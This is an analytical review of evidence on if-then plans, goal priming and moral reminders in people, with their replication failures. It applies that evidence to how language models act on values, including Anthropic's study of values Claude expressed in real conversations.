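Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests in a meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. The measure *d* expresses the difference between two groups relative to how widely people's scores vary:

*d* = (average with a plan − average without a plan) / standard deviation

A *d* of 0 means the plan made no difference. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than 74% of people without one.

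The estimate fell as the evidence grew. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), first published online in 2024, analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was thinking, emotion or behaviour. Its abstract doesn't give an overall average, but two summaries, The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* and a blog post of the same title by the consultant Yu-kai Chou, both put it at 0.36. They also report that the effect on behaviour was the smallest, at 0.27. Behaviour is the most relevant outcome for values, which have to change what an agent does.

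| Estimate | *d* | Share of people without a plan whom the average planner outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests (2006) | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| Behaviour change only | 0.27 | 61% |
| All outcomes, trim-and-fill correction | 0.35 | 64% |
| All outcomes, robust Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 56% |

The last two rows also come from the summaries and correct for publication bias. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. If the results are lopsided, as though small studies with weak results were missing, trim-and-fill adds estimates of the missing studies. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many statistical models, including some that assume there is no effect and some that assume significant results are more likely to be published.

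The two corrections give considerably different estimates, and the lower one may be too low. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a critique of the Bayesian method in general, argues that the method pulls estimates towards zero both through its starting assumption about the size of the effect and through the weight it gives to there being no effect. The second pull should matter little here, because Chou reports that the analysis found extreme evidence for a real effect. The first should also be weak, because there are so many tests. The low estimate therefore probably depends mostly on how the method models the missing studies. Plans have a real average effect, but it is small and well below the 2006 figure.

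Studies of children have had similar results. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026) combined 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found an effect of 0.31 on a scale almost identical to *d*. The effect was stronger in younger children, which fits the idea that plans help most when people find it hard to control their behaviour.

Results from individual trials vary widely around these averages. In a trial of 114 women at a rural English medical practice, 92% of those who planned when, where and how to make an appointment attended cervical screening, compared with 69% of the others. In a trial of 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to a phone call that prompted a voting plan and 42.9% among those assigned to no call. Many people in the first group never answered. For those reached,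 the estimated gain was 4.1 percentage points, which includes any effect of the call itself. The Behavioral Scientist, which describes both trials, notes that the women in the screening trial were already highly motivated.

### Snack cravings and tennis matches

Achtziger, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2008), in *Implementation Intentions and Shielding Goal Striving From Unwanted Thoughts and Feelings*, tested whether if-then plans could protect a goal that people were already pursuing. Most earlier trials had used plans to help people get started, with a time or place as the cue. Here the cue was a thought or feeling that threatened the goal. The same thought or feeling can arise in many settings, so a person doesn't have to predict every situation that might tempt her.

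In the first experiment, 92 students at a British university reported which high-fat food they had eaten most often in the past week and how many times. They rated how strongly they intended to halve that number in the coming week. The researchers then asked a randomly chosen group to tell themselves three times, "if I think about my chosen food, then I will ignore that thought". The others received no such instruction. A week later, everyone reported how often they had eaten the food.

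Students with the plan went from about 4.3 occasions a week to 2.7, and the others from 4.0 to 3.3. The planners therefore cut down by 0.87 more occasions on average (*d* of about 0.4). This result was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and the two groups' consumption in the final week did not differ significantly. Achtziger and colleagues concluded that the planners had met their goal of halving their consumption, because their final average (2.71) was not significantly above half of their starting average (2.15). Failing to detect a difference of that size in about 50 people is weak evidence that they had reached the target.

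The plan seemed to help only students who strongly intended to cut down. It was associated with 1.76 fewer occasions among students whose intentions were one standard deviation above the mean, but had no significant effect among those with weak or average intentions. More than half of the sample scored below the midpoint of the intention scale, so the average result mostly describes students who were not very committed to eating less.

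The second experiment involved 107 tennis players, aged 14 to 68, from German leagues. A researcher visited each player at home the day before a match. One group received no goal. Another adopted the goal of playing every ball with full concentration and effort in order to win. A third adopted the same goal and also wrote four if-then plans. These players chose the inner states, such as anger or exhaustion, that most often hurt their game from a list of 18. They then matched each state to a response, such as calming themselves down, from a list of 102. After the match, the players and their trainers or teammates rated the players' performance and fitness compared with earlier matches.

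The goal alone made no detectable difference. On a scale where 0 was the average for all players, those without a goal scored −0.15, those with only the goal −0.10 and those with plans 0.23. Players with plans reported no more commitment to the goal than players with only the goal, so extra motivation is unlikely to explain their higher scores. The trainers and teammates did not know which group a player was in.

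Neither experiment isolates the effect of the if-then form. The tennis players with plans had also read 102 pieces of advice on coping with pressure, and the students with plans had learned to ignore their cravings. The comparison groups received no equivalent advice. A fairer control group would have received the same advice without linking it to a cue. The outcomes were also self-reports and ratings, and the researchers did not measure who won the tennis matches.

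### When plans work

The 642-test analysis found larger effects when plans had an if-then format, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. Chou reports average effects of 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for other formats, and of 0.45 for rehearsed plans and 0.33 for unrehearsed ones. These comparisons are between different studies, which may also have differed in participants or tasks.

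Motivation also matters within studies. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer asked 85 students how many hours a day they intended to study in the coming week, and had about half of them write down where and when. Planning added about 1.4 hours a day among students who intended to study a lot, and a non-significant 0.3 hours among those who intended to study little. The difference might be partly a ceiling effect, since a student who means to study for one hour and does so has no shortfall for a plan to fix.

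A goal's fit with a person's values may matter too. *Self-regulatory Problems*, a research summary, cites work by Koestner and colleagues in which if-then plans did more to help people complete personal projects when the projects matched their own interests and values. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, report that people completed difficult projects about three times as often when they had made such plans. That study was correlational, so the people who made plans may have been keener from the start.

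### What plans cost

In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer connect the drawbacks of if-then plans to the mechanisms that produce their benefits. When one cue becomes easier to notice, people can miss others. In an experiment that Bieleke and colleagues describe, 56 students listened to a story and typed the first letter of every five-letter word they heard. All of them knew that "mouse" and "Laura" would come up, and some also formed if-then plans for these two words. The planners caught the two words more often (21.4 times on average, against 19.7) but caught fewer of the other five-letter words (10.6 against 12.4). The totals were 32.0 and 32.1, so the plans changed which words the students caught without increasing the total.

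Planners can also miss another route to the goal, even when it is better or the only one left. In another experiment, 102 students had to find the actor Bill Murray's year of birth while visiting a series of websites. Some planned to look it up when they reached the film database IMDb. They succeeded more often than students without a plan when IMDb came up, but less often when the only useful site was Wikipedia, though the answer was just as easy to find there.

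If-then plans also work in situations that resemble the planned one. In a driving simulator, 139 drivers made plans to avoid speeding in particular situations, such as after being stuck behind a slow vehicle. The plans reduced speeding in those situations and in similar ones, but not in dissimilar ones.

Resemblance can also mislead people. Bieleke and three colleagues asked students to sort geometric figures by pressing keys. Students who formed an if-then plan for one critical figure sorted it about 100 milliseconds faster than students with only a goal, and with similar accuracy. When another figure looked like the critical one but needed a different key, accuracy was 90.5% with the plan and 94.3% without. When a figure looked different but needed the same key, accuracy was 83.7% with the plan and 90.5% without. The plan made responses depend more on appearance, which was incidental to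 this task.

Choosing a broader cue may reduce these problems. Among 133 office workers, one plan for whenever they were tempted not to exercise worked as well over two months as plans for ten specific obstacles. But a broad cue still has to be recognisable. The Behavioral Scientist points out that "If I have time, then I will study" leaves the hardest decision open, because the person must still judge whether she has time. Adding more plans isn't a reliable solution either. Bieleke and colleagues cite studies in which several plans worked less well than one, although the tennis players each had four.

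A plan can also specify a poor response. In a trial with 62 students who had to hold two interlocked rings apart, some planned to ignore the strain when it became too great. They lasted no longer than the others and reported more exhaustion (9.4 against 8.2 on a scale up to 11). Bieleke and colleagues suggest that trying to ignore a sensation can bring it to mind more often. If so, the plan to ignore thoughts of snacks would carry the same risk.

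### Can a cue replace the goal?

Nearly all of these trials compare a goal with the same goal plus an if-then plan. They therefore show what a cue adds to a goal, but provide little evidence about how a cue would work without one or whether cue-linked commitments are stronger than general ones. For an AI model, the trials are closer to adding a reminder to a model that already values honesty than to replacing its honesty with a rule.

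The second experiment by Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer came closer to separating the two. Forty students, after exclusions, solved visual puzzles with instructions to be as accurate as possible. Half had planned to press the key quickly once they thought they had the answer, while the others had made an irrelevant plan. Before the puzzles, the students did a word search that contained either words about speed, meant to activate a goal of being fast, or neutral words. Their average times per puzzle were:

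| Word search | Irrelevant plan | Plan to answer quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 6.1 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Words about speed | 6.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The plan saved 2.6 seconds when the speed goal was supposedly active and 0.7 seconds when it was not. This supports the claim that an active goal makes a plan more effective, but it does not show that a plan works only with an active goal, as the researchers concluded. The 0.7-second saving was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), but it corresponds to a *d* of 0.56, larger than the average across the 642 tests, and with about ten students in each group, a real effect of that size could easily miss significance. The experiment also relies on word puzzles to activate a goal outside awareness, a disputed method.

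A cue can start an action that the person didn't want at that moment. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer retell the case of a man who decided to buy a magazine at the end of the day and thought through which shelves he would search. Later, while crossing the street near the newsstand, he found himself standing in front of it. He still wanted the magazine, but he had not meant to get it then. Such slips are rare, and the results on motivation suggest that plans usually depend on the goal behind them.

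The best evidence about how strong a plan is once active comes from three experiments with 240 students, which Bieleke and colleagues review. The students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible. One matching card appeared before the others, so choosing it served the goal best, but it had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with only a goal chose the card less and less (from 73.6% in the first quarter of the experiment to 60.2% in the last), while students with a plan hardly changed (from 72.4% to 70.0%). When the card cost them money, both groups chose it less over time (from 59.9% to 39.0% with only a goal, and from 72.1% to 30.5% with a plan).

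So the plan strengthened the commitment when keeping it was a minor annoyance, but not when keeping it had a serious downside. This flexibility is useful for sorting cards quickly, but it would be a weakness in a value such as honesty, because an agent has most reason to lie when telling the truth has serious downsides.

### If-then instructions in language models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model acts on a value more reliably when given an if-then instruction than when given a general principle. Several studies have examined similar questions.

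*C3AI* (2025) examined how well small models followed the principles they were trained on. The models did better with specific, negative principles, such as avoiding harmful content. They did poorly with abstract, positive ones, such as benefiting humanity, where they won fewer than 35% of comparisons. This resembles the advantage of specific plans in people, but the easier principles were also negative and were not if-then rules. The base model had only eight billion parameters, so larger current models may handle abstract principles better.

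A test of formatting instructions suggests the opposite. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models a formatting instruction together with another task, such as a mathematics problem, in more than 8,000 prompts. The extra task reduced compliance by 2% to 21%. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the answer, such as finishing with a set phrase, and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something. An instruction about the ending is in effect an if-then plan, because the model has to act when it reaches a certain point, while an instruction to avoid something applies throughout. In this test, then, the extra task disrupted the cued instructions more. This may be because avoidance is easier, since a model will often leave out a word even without being told to.

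Models can also remember a fact and still fail to act on it. *TriggerBench* (2026) compared the two abilities on the same texts. Leading models answered direct questions about earlier information with about 98% accuracy in texts of up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but were clearly worse at raising it unprompted when a later event made it important. They struggled more when the later event didn't explicitly refer back to the information. Some strong reasoning models tended to give reminders all the time, which caught more of the relevant cases but also raised more false alarms. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy modelled on human planning, in which a separate system stores the agent's intentions, checks whether a suitable cue has appeared and decides whether to act. The model would then no longer have to do all the work of noticing cues itself.

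The theoretical arguments also conflict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution (a document that sets out a model's values) should cope better with new circumstances if it favours judgement over rules. The Bill Murray experiment gives this some support, since the planners did worse when their cue never appeared. But *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a general principle such as "be helpful" often doesn't settle what to do in a particular case. If-then plans solve a similar problem for people by settling the decision in advance.

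An experiment could test both arguments by giving the same model a general principle, an if-then rule, both or neither. The test cases should include the situation in the rule, situations that only look like it, and others where the same value matters but the rule doesn't apply. If models behave like the students who listened for five-letter words, a rule such as "if you cannot open a file, say so" would make a model report files it couldn't open more often, but might also make it less likely to mention a failed calculation.

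## Priming studies and their replications

Priming studies test whether an incidental cue can activate a goal or value without the person noticing its influence. This is a bolder claim than saying that if-then plans work, since people who make those plans choose the cue themselves and know what it is for. If it is true, words that someone happened to read in a puzzle could change how hard she worked or how honestly she reported her results. Hundreds of published experiments seem to support the claim, but independent teams have mostly failed to replicate their results.

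### The achievement-word experiment

In 2001, the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues reported a set of experiments that became a model for later work. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. Students began with a word-search puzzle. For one group, the hidden words included "win", "compete" and "succeed", while the other group searched for neutral words such as "ranch", "carpet" and "river". Everyone then searched more puzzles for words on a theme, such as food or colours. Among the 78 students in the original experiment, those who had seen achievement words did better on the later puzzles. Harris and colleagues estimate the effect at about *d* = 0.70.

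Bargh and colleagues concluded that the achievement words had activated a goal of performing well, which the students then pursued without knowing it. This is a stronger claim than that "doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse". They argued that it was a goal because the accessibility of an idea fades, as it did in the 1988 experiment on persistent and stubborn people, whereas a goal should stay active or grow stronger until the person attains it. The effect more than doubled when students spent five minutes drawing a family tree between the first puzzle and the others.

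Harris and colleagues repeated both versions. Their students picked a sealed puzzle out of a box, so the experimenter could not know which words they had seen. Without a delay, 48 students who had seen achievement words found an average of 17.8 words in the later puzzles, and 50 who had seen neutral words found 19.4. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. With the five-minute delay, both groups found an average of 19.3. If the true effect size (*d*) had been 0.70, the two experiments would have had a 93% and an 80% chance of detecting it. But they could easily have missed a small effect, since each had less than a 20% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.

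The original result may have been a fluke, or it may have come from the layout of the puzzles. Bargh and colleagues apparently used only one puzzle for each group. If the achievement puzzle contained many words along a certain diagonal, and the later puzzles did too, students could have picked up a useful search habit that had nothing to do with achievement. Harris and colleagues used five layouts per group to prevent this. Bargh suggested that their replication might have failed because the experimenter was not in the room. Harris and colleagues point out that other researchers have reported priming effects over the internet, with no experimenter present.

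### Three favourable syntheses

Two failed replications are weak evidence about a whole field, and meta-analyses of the published studies have found clear average effects. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 352 effects from 133 studies. In each study, people came across words linked to an action or goal, and researchers then measured their behavior. The analysis excluded studies that measured only accessibility, attitudes or intentions. The average effect was *d* = 0.35. It was larger for goals that people valued more, and there was some evidence that it persisted over time.

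*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37. It compared behavioural primes, which point to an action or goal (such as "succeed"), with non-behavioural ones, such as "church" or a faint picture of banknotes. The two kinds had similar effects overall. But when something made people value the behaviour less, the effect of behavioural primes shrank, while the effect of non-behavioural primes did not change. This fits the idea that behavioural primes work through goals, because a reminder of a goal should have little effect on someone who no longer wants to reach it.

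The largest effects come from outside the laboratory. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (Latham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found an average effect of 0.67 in 11 field samples with 534 people, compared with 0.44 in laboratory experiments. Most of the field participants worked in call centres, but some were students, whose exam grades were the outcome, and one sample was made up of commuters who thought of uses for a coat hanger. In the best-known of these field experiments, fund-raisers who could see a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30% more money than their colleagues.

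An effect of 0.67 is suspiciously large because it would mean that a photograph whose influence nobody notices works about twice as well as setting people an explicit goal. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, note that setting an explicit goal has an average effect of 0.34 on behaviour.

### How selection can create an effect

Combining many studies reduces the random error in each, but it cannot bring back results that nobody published. A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a prime has no effect at all, and 200 teams each test it on 30 people who see the prime and 30 who don't, which is about the average size of the field studies. In groups this small, *d* has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant. By luck alone, about 5 of the 200 teams (2.5%) will get a significant result in the predicted direction,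 and their average *d* will be about 0.62. The other 195 will average just below zero. If journals publish the 5 successes and 5 of the other studies, the published average is

(5 × 0.62 + 5 × (−0.02)) / 10 = 0.30

These ten studies have 600 participants in total, so the standard error of the average is about 0.08. The effect therefore appears to be more than 3.5 standard errors above zero, and a meta-analyst who trusted the published studies would be almost certain it was real.

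The number of unpublished studies can be much smaller than 190 if researchers choose among several outcomes, or decide which participants to exclude after seeing the data, because each choice gives them another chance of a significant result. If this raised the rate of lucky successes from 2.5% to 10%, 50 teams would be enough to produce the same five.

One sign of selection is that smaller studies report larger effects, since only a large effect is significant in a small sample. Shanks and Vadillo found this pattern in their own set of 13 field effects, from 683 people. The average effect was 0.64 before they applied several corrections for missing studies. One of the two methods they considered acceptable for data like these reduced the average to 0.30 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70). The other gave −0.71, which they attributed to sampling error. A method they rejected left the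 average at 0.64. These corrections disagree too much to establish the true size of the effect, but they show that the uncorrected average is poor evidence that the effect exists.

Latham and colleagues replied that no company will hire more staff to give a psychologist a larger sample, and that meta-analysis exists to overcome the problem of small samples. They also had no motive to select field studies with large effects, because they had predicted smaller effects in the field than in the laboratory. Both points are fair, but neither addresses missing studies. They wrote that the possibility of publication bias is "self-evident" with so few field experiments.

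In a blog post, Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reports that 78% of the effects from Latham and his close collaborators were statistically significant, compared with 24% of those from other laboratories. Latham's three early call-centre experiments, which had 80, 20 and 44 participants, were all only just significant, with test statistics of 2.23, 2.23 and 2.04. Schimmack calculates that independent experiments would produce results this close together about 1% of the time. Latham told him that there were no unpublished failures, and that his studies probably all worked because he ran pilot studies first. Pilot studies could well raise the success rate, but they would not make the results so similar. However, three results are very few for a test of this kind.

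Schimmack discusses four later experiments by Latham and a colleague that tested the photograph with and without feedback on performance. Without feedback, the photograph's average effect was 0.13, and the confidence interval included zero. The photograph seemed to help mainly when people also learned how well they were doing. Feedback is arguably a relevant cue, since it tells a person whether she needs to try harder.

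Schimmack's critique of the larger synthesis, Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), focuses on preregistration, which means publicly recording a study's hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so that researchers have less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. According to Schimmack, only 3 of the 224 reports that Dai and colleagues covered were preregistered, and their average effect was about 0.02, compared with 0.37 for the rest. Three reports are too few to be conclusive. He also notes that 84% of the effects came from primes that participants could consciously see, and only 38% from studies that questioned participants carefully afterwards about what they had noticed. Even if the average of 0.37 were accurate, much of it could come from people who noticed the cue and responded deliberately.

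### Replications by original and independent teams

Repeating the experiments is a better way to avoid selection. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat 49 published findings as exactly as possible. The original studies had an average of 63 participants and an average effect of 0.72. The replications had an average of 434 participants, although half had 126 or fewer.

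The result depended almost entirely on who ran the replication. When the team included an author of the original study, 12 of 18 attempts produced a significant effect in the original direction, with an average *d* of 0.40. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average *d* was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03. If none of the effects were real, each independent attempt would still have a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in that direction by chance, and the probability of no successes in 52 attempts would be 0.975⁵², or about 27%. The independent results are therefore consistent with the primes having no effect.

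Albarracin and Dai (2021) defend priming in *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*. They object that replicators pick a handful of old, well-known studies by unclear criteria and then dismiss the whole field. This objection reasonably limits what the replications show, because the 49 findings are not a random sample of the hundreds published, and a few untested effects may be real. Albarracin and Dai also argue that an average effect of 0.35 is ordinary for psychology; behavioural interventions, for example, average 0.21. But selection can easily produce an average effect of that size too.

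Their strongest objection is that replicators often don't check whether the prime still brings the right idea to mind. A word list that made students in Florida think of action in 2006 may not do so elsewhere 13 years later. In a large replication of one of Albarracin's own experiments, the replicators did check, but the check failed to show that the words had activated the intended ideas. A replication like this can't show whether an active idea changes behaviour, because the idea was probably never active.

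Other defenders argue more broadly that priming depends on subtle features of the context, so a failed replication may only mean that some hidden condition was absent. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that all 52 independent teams would have had to run into such a condition by accident. The results also varied no more than chance alone would produce, which counts against this defence, because they should have varied more if hidden conditions switched the effects on in some laboratories and off in others.

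Albarracin and Dai give an example of how delicate the effects are supposed to be. In research on a game that mixed cooperation and competition, players who had seen the words "act nice" became more cooperative, while those who had seen "nice act" became less so, supposedly because the phrase suggested that they had already been nice enough. If this is right, swapping two words can reverse the influence of a moral cue. Defending the theory of priming this way therefore implies that incidental cues are even less dependable.

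### Reminders of morality

Most of these experiments concern achievement, which is more a goal than a moral value. The best-known test of a moral value is an experiment on honesty that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes the original and reports an attempt to repeat it in 25 laboratories.

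In the original study, 229 participants wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers, looking in each for two that add up to 10. Two randomly chosen people would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Half of the participants tore out the sheet of grids and kept it, so nobody could check what they reported. The others handed theirs in.

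Mazar, Amir and Ariely theorized that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. They expected the Commandments to reduce cheating because a moral reminder should make a small lie harder to ignore. In this report's terms, the relevant cue was the chance to lie for money, which everyone who kept the sheet had. The Commandments were an incidental cue, since people who had just listed ten novels had the same reasons to report their scores honestly.

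The replication followed a plan that the original authors had approved. Its main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. The average numbers of grids solved were:

| | 2008, could cheat | 2008, could not cheat | 2018, could cheat | 2018, could not cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the Ten Commandments | 2.77 | 3.12 | 3.55 | 3.20 |
| Listed ten books | 4.22 | 3.06 | 3.35 | 3.24 |

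In the 2008 study, the reminder appeared to eliminate cheating. Among people who could cheat, those who had listed the Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer grids than those who had listed books (*d* = 0.48). In the replication, the Commandments group reported solving 0.11 more, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. This pooled figure differs from the simple averages in the table because it is weighted toward laboratories with more precise estimates. None of the 19 laboratories found a significant reduction, and their results varied no more than chance would predict.

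But the replication has a weakness as a test of moral reminders, because there was hardly any cheating to prevent. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat reported only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in 2008. So even a reminder that stopped all cheating could have lowered the reports by only about 0.15 grids. The replication clearly rules out a reduction of the original size, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a reminder would stop someone who was about to cheat.

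Some of the apparent cheating in 2008 may also have been honest error. The original researchers counted the correct solutions of people who handed in their sheets but relied on the reports of those who kept them, so honest mistakes in those reports would have looked like cheating. The replication used people's own reports in every group. This difference in scoring cannot explain the original effect of the Commandments, because both groups in that comparison reported their own scores.

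Amir, Mazar and Ariely, who ran the original study, responded in *Replicating the Effect of the Accessibility of Moral Standards on Dishonesty* (2018). The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the dispute, *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, gives two of their explanations. The replication tested people in smaller groups, and its participants may have known more about research on dishonesty. Smaller groups could make people feel less anonymous, which would help to explain why so few cheated. Verschuere adds that students at the elite university where the original study took place may have thought differently about the rewards and the risk of being caught. He also says the original result may have been a chance finding.

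Evidence on other moral cues follows the same pattern. Dai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 92 effects in which religious primes, such as the word "God", increased helpful or generous behaviour, with an average effect size of 0.40. But Shanks and Vadillo cite a comprehensive meta-analysis that found no overall effect from pictures of watching eyes, which researchers had put up to encourage donations or hand-washing. Harris and colleagues list another study from their laboratory, *Can the goal of honesty be primed?*, among direct replications that failed.

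### Values that are central to a person

A cue might still work for people who already care about the value. Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision Making*, proposed that a value guides a choice when it is both active and central to how a person sees herself. In their research, activating environmental values made environmentally friendly choices more likely, but mainly among people to whom those values were central.

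This agrees with some of the evidence above. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects for goals that people valued more, and they cite experiments in which primes related to drinks affected how much people drank only if they were thirsty. If-then plans also helped students cut down on snacks only when they strongly intended to. In each case, the cue seems to activate only motives that people already have.

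Without a large independent replication, however, the result by Verplanken and Holland is only a plausible hypothesis. Researchers can measure how central a value is to someone, but they can't assign it at random. People who care about the environment may also know more about which products harm it, and that knowledge could explain some of the difference in their choices. Sample size is also a problem. Showing that a cue works better for one half of the participants than for the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and most priming studies were too small to detect even the average effect.

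The replication by Verschuere and colleagues included a rough test of the same idea, because a religious reminder should mean more to religious people. The Commandments did not reduce cheating more in laboratories whose participants were more religious, and the trend went slightly the other way, though not significantly. But the analysis compared laboratory averages, which can hide differences between individuals, and participants cheated so little that even the most devout had little room to improve.

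If centrality does matter, a value could be central to someone and still have low reach. For example, a committed environmentalist shopping for a television might not think about electricity use until she sees the energy label, but her concern may then outweigh a large difference in price.

### Weak cues and weak values

Most priming studies measure only the final behaviour, so when a cue has no effect, researchers can't tell whether it failed to activate the value or whether the value was active but too weak to change behaviour. The failed replications therefore don't show that cued values are weak once they are active. To test strength, researchers would first have to confirm that the value was active, perhaps with a lexical decision task, and then raise the reward for acting against it until people gave in.

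The replications show that incidental cues are an unreliable way to activate values in people. This is partly reassuring, because people whose honesty depended on the words in a puzzle would be easy to corrupt. The replications don't show that relevant cues are unreliable, such as the medical file that makes the clerk think about privacy, because none of these experiments tested a cue of that kind.

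The priming results also don't predict how language models respond to text. A person who reads "succeed" in a puzzle has memories, a mood and plans, so the word is only one influence among many. A model has its trained weights and the text in front of it, so a few extra sentences can make up much of the difference between one situation and another. Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant text considerably changed the moral choices of small models, whereas the average effect in independent priming replications with people was almost exactly zero. Only experiments on larger models can show how far they share this sensitivity.

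## Values observed in real conversations with AI models

To learn which values an AI model shows in ordinary use, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on its chat service, Claude.ai. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) reports that Claude expressed a few values in many kinds of task and thousands of others mostly in particular situations. The models studied are now old, with 91% of the conversations using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

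### From chats to a list of values

Some questions, such as what the capital of France is, have little to do with values, so the researchers first had a small Claude model sort the conversations by how much judgement they required. It kept 308,210 of them (44%), including ones about changing careers or designing a workout routine. Human reviewers checked 90 conversations and agreed with the decision to keep or drop them in 97.8% of cases.

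The study's filter dropped requests to debug a function or list the symptoms of diabetes because its instructions classed them as mainly factual. Honesty matters a great deal in such cases, for example when a programmer's fix does not work, so the study only partly measures how constant Claude's honesty is.

The researchers defined a value as any view about what is good or important that appeared to influence a response. They inferred values from what Claude wrote and made no claim about what was happening inside the model. For example, if a user complains that her job is not the one she signed up for, advice to reshape the role suggests that Claude values personal agency, while advice to treat it as a chance to learn suggests that it values professional growth.

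To protect users' privacy, nobody read the sampled chats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values in each chat as labels of one to four words, leaving out private information. The system then deleted any label that came from only one or a few conversations and checked the rest again for private details.

Reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and accepted the labels in 98.8% of cases. This probably overstates the accuracy, because the reviewers judged an existing list rather than writing their own independently. The researchers also did not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another.

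The paper notes that a value expressed in Claude's text may not be Claude's own. When Claude writes a prayer on request, the prayer expresses religious devotion, but this does not mean Claude is devout. Some of the variety in the list of values therefore comes from what users asked for.

The labels included 3,307 distinct values. Software converted each value into numbers representing its meaning and grouped values with similar numbers. A language model named the groups, and the researchers corrected the names. Repeating the process produced 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical values (31.4% of values expressed), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%).

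### Common and situational values

The left half of this table lists the five most common values and the share of the 308,210 conversations in which each appeared. The right half lists values that appeared more often than expected in certain situations.

| Common value | Share of conversations | Situational value | Where it was unusually common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Healthy boundaries | Relationship advice |
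| Professionalism | 22.9% | Historical accuracy | Disputed historical events |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Human agency | Ethics of technology |
| Clarity | 16.6% | Intellectual humility | Philosophical talk about AI consciousness |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | Harm prevention | Conversations where Claude resisted the user |

The five most common values made up nearly 24% of all the values Claude expressed. Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

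The common values look ambient and the situational ones look context-activated, but the percentages do not measure how many conversations a value influenced. Claude was presumably trying to help in nearly every conversation, yet "helpfulness" appears in fewer than a quarter. The labelling model seems to have listed the values that stood out, so a value may have influenced a conversation without being labelled.

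The common values were also constant only relative to other values. Huang and colleagues measured constancy with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a value's frequency across tasks divided by its average frequency. The lowest figures were 1.23 for transparency, 1.30 for helpfulness and 1.42 for thoroughness. These are high, since a value that appeared in 5% of conversations for two tasks and 50% for a third would score only 1.06. Some of the variation may be noise from rare tasks, but even Claude's steadiest values seem to have been much more visible in some tasks than in others.

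### How strong the associations are

To find the situational values, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would have done so by chance. The statistic they used is the adjusted Pearson residual:

residual = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *v*)(1 − *t*))

Here *O* is the observed number of conversations with both the value and the task, and *E* is the number expected if the two were unrelated. The share of all conversations with the value is *v*, and the share with the task is *t*. Because the researchers tested 3,307 values, they counted a residual as significant only if it exceeded 4.33, a level that chance alone would rarely produce even in that many tests. The value of historical accuracy and the task of analyzing controversial historical events had a residual of 24.55.

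Some invented numbers show what a residual of about this size can mean. Suppose that 1% of 300,000 conversations express a certain value and 1% involve a certain task. By chance, 30 conversations would have both. If 150 do, the residual is

(150 − 30) / √(30 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 22.1

The association is highly significant, and the value is five times as common in this task as overall, but it still appears in only 5% of the task's conversations (150 of 3,000). With a tenth as many conversations and the same percentages, the residual would be 7.0. A large residual is therefore good evidence that a value depends on the situation, but it does not measure how reliably the situation brings the value out. Huang and colleagues treat a larger residual as a stronger association, which is misleading when one task or value is much more common than another.

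### Users' own values as cues

Claude often expressed the same value as the user. It expressed transparency in 17.4% of all the conversations but in 54.8% of those where the user also expressed it. For professionalism, the figures were 22.9% and 69.1%. This pattern resembles the opening example, in which a model was honest mainly when the prompt mentioned honesty.

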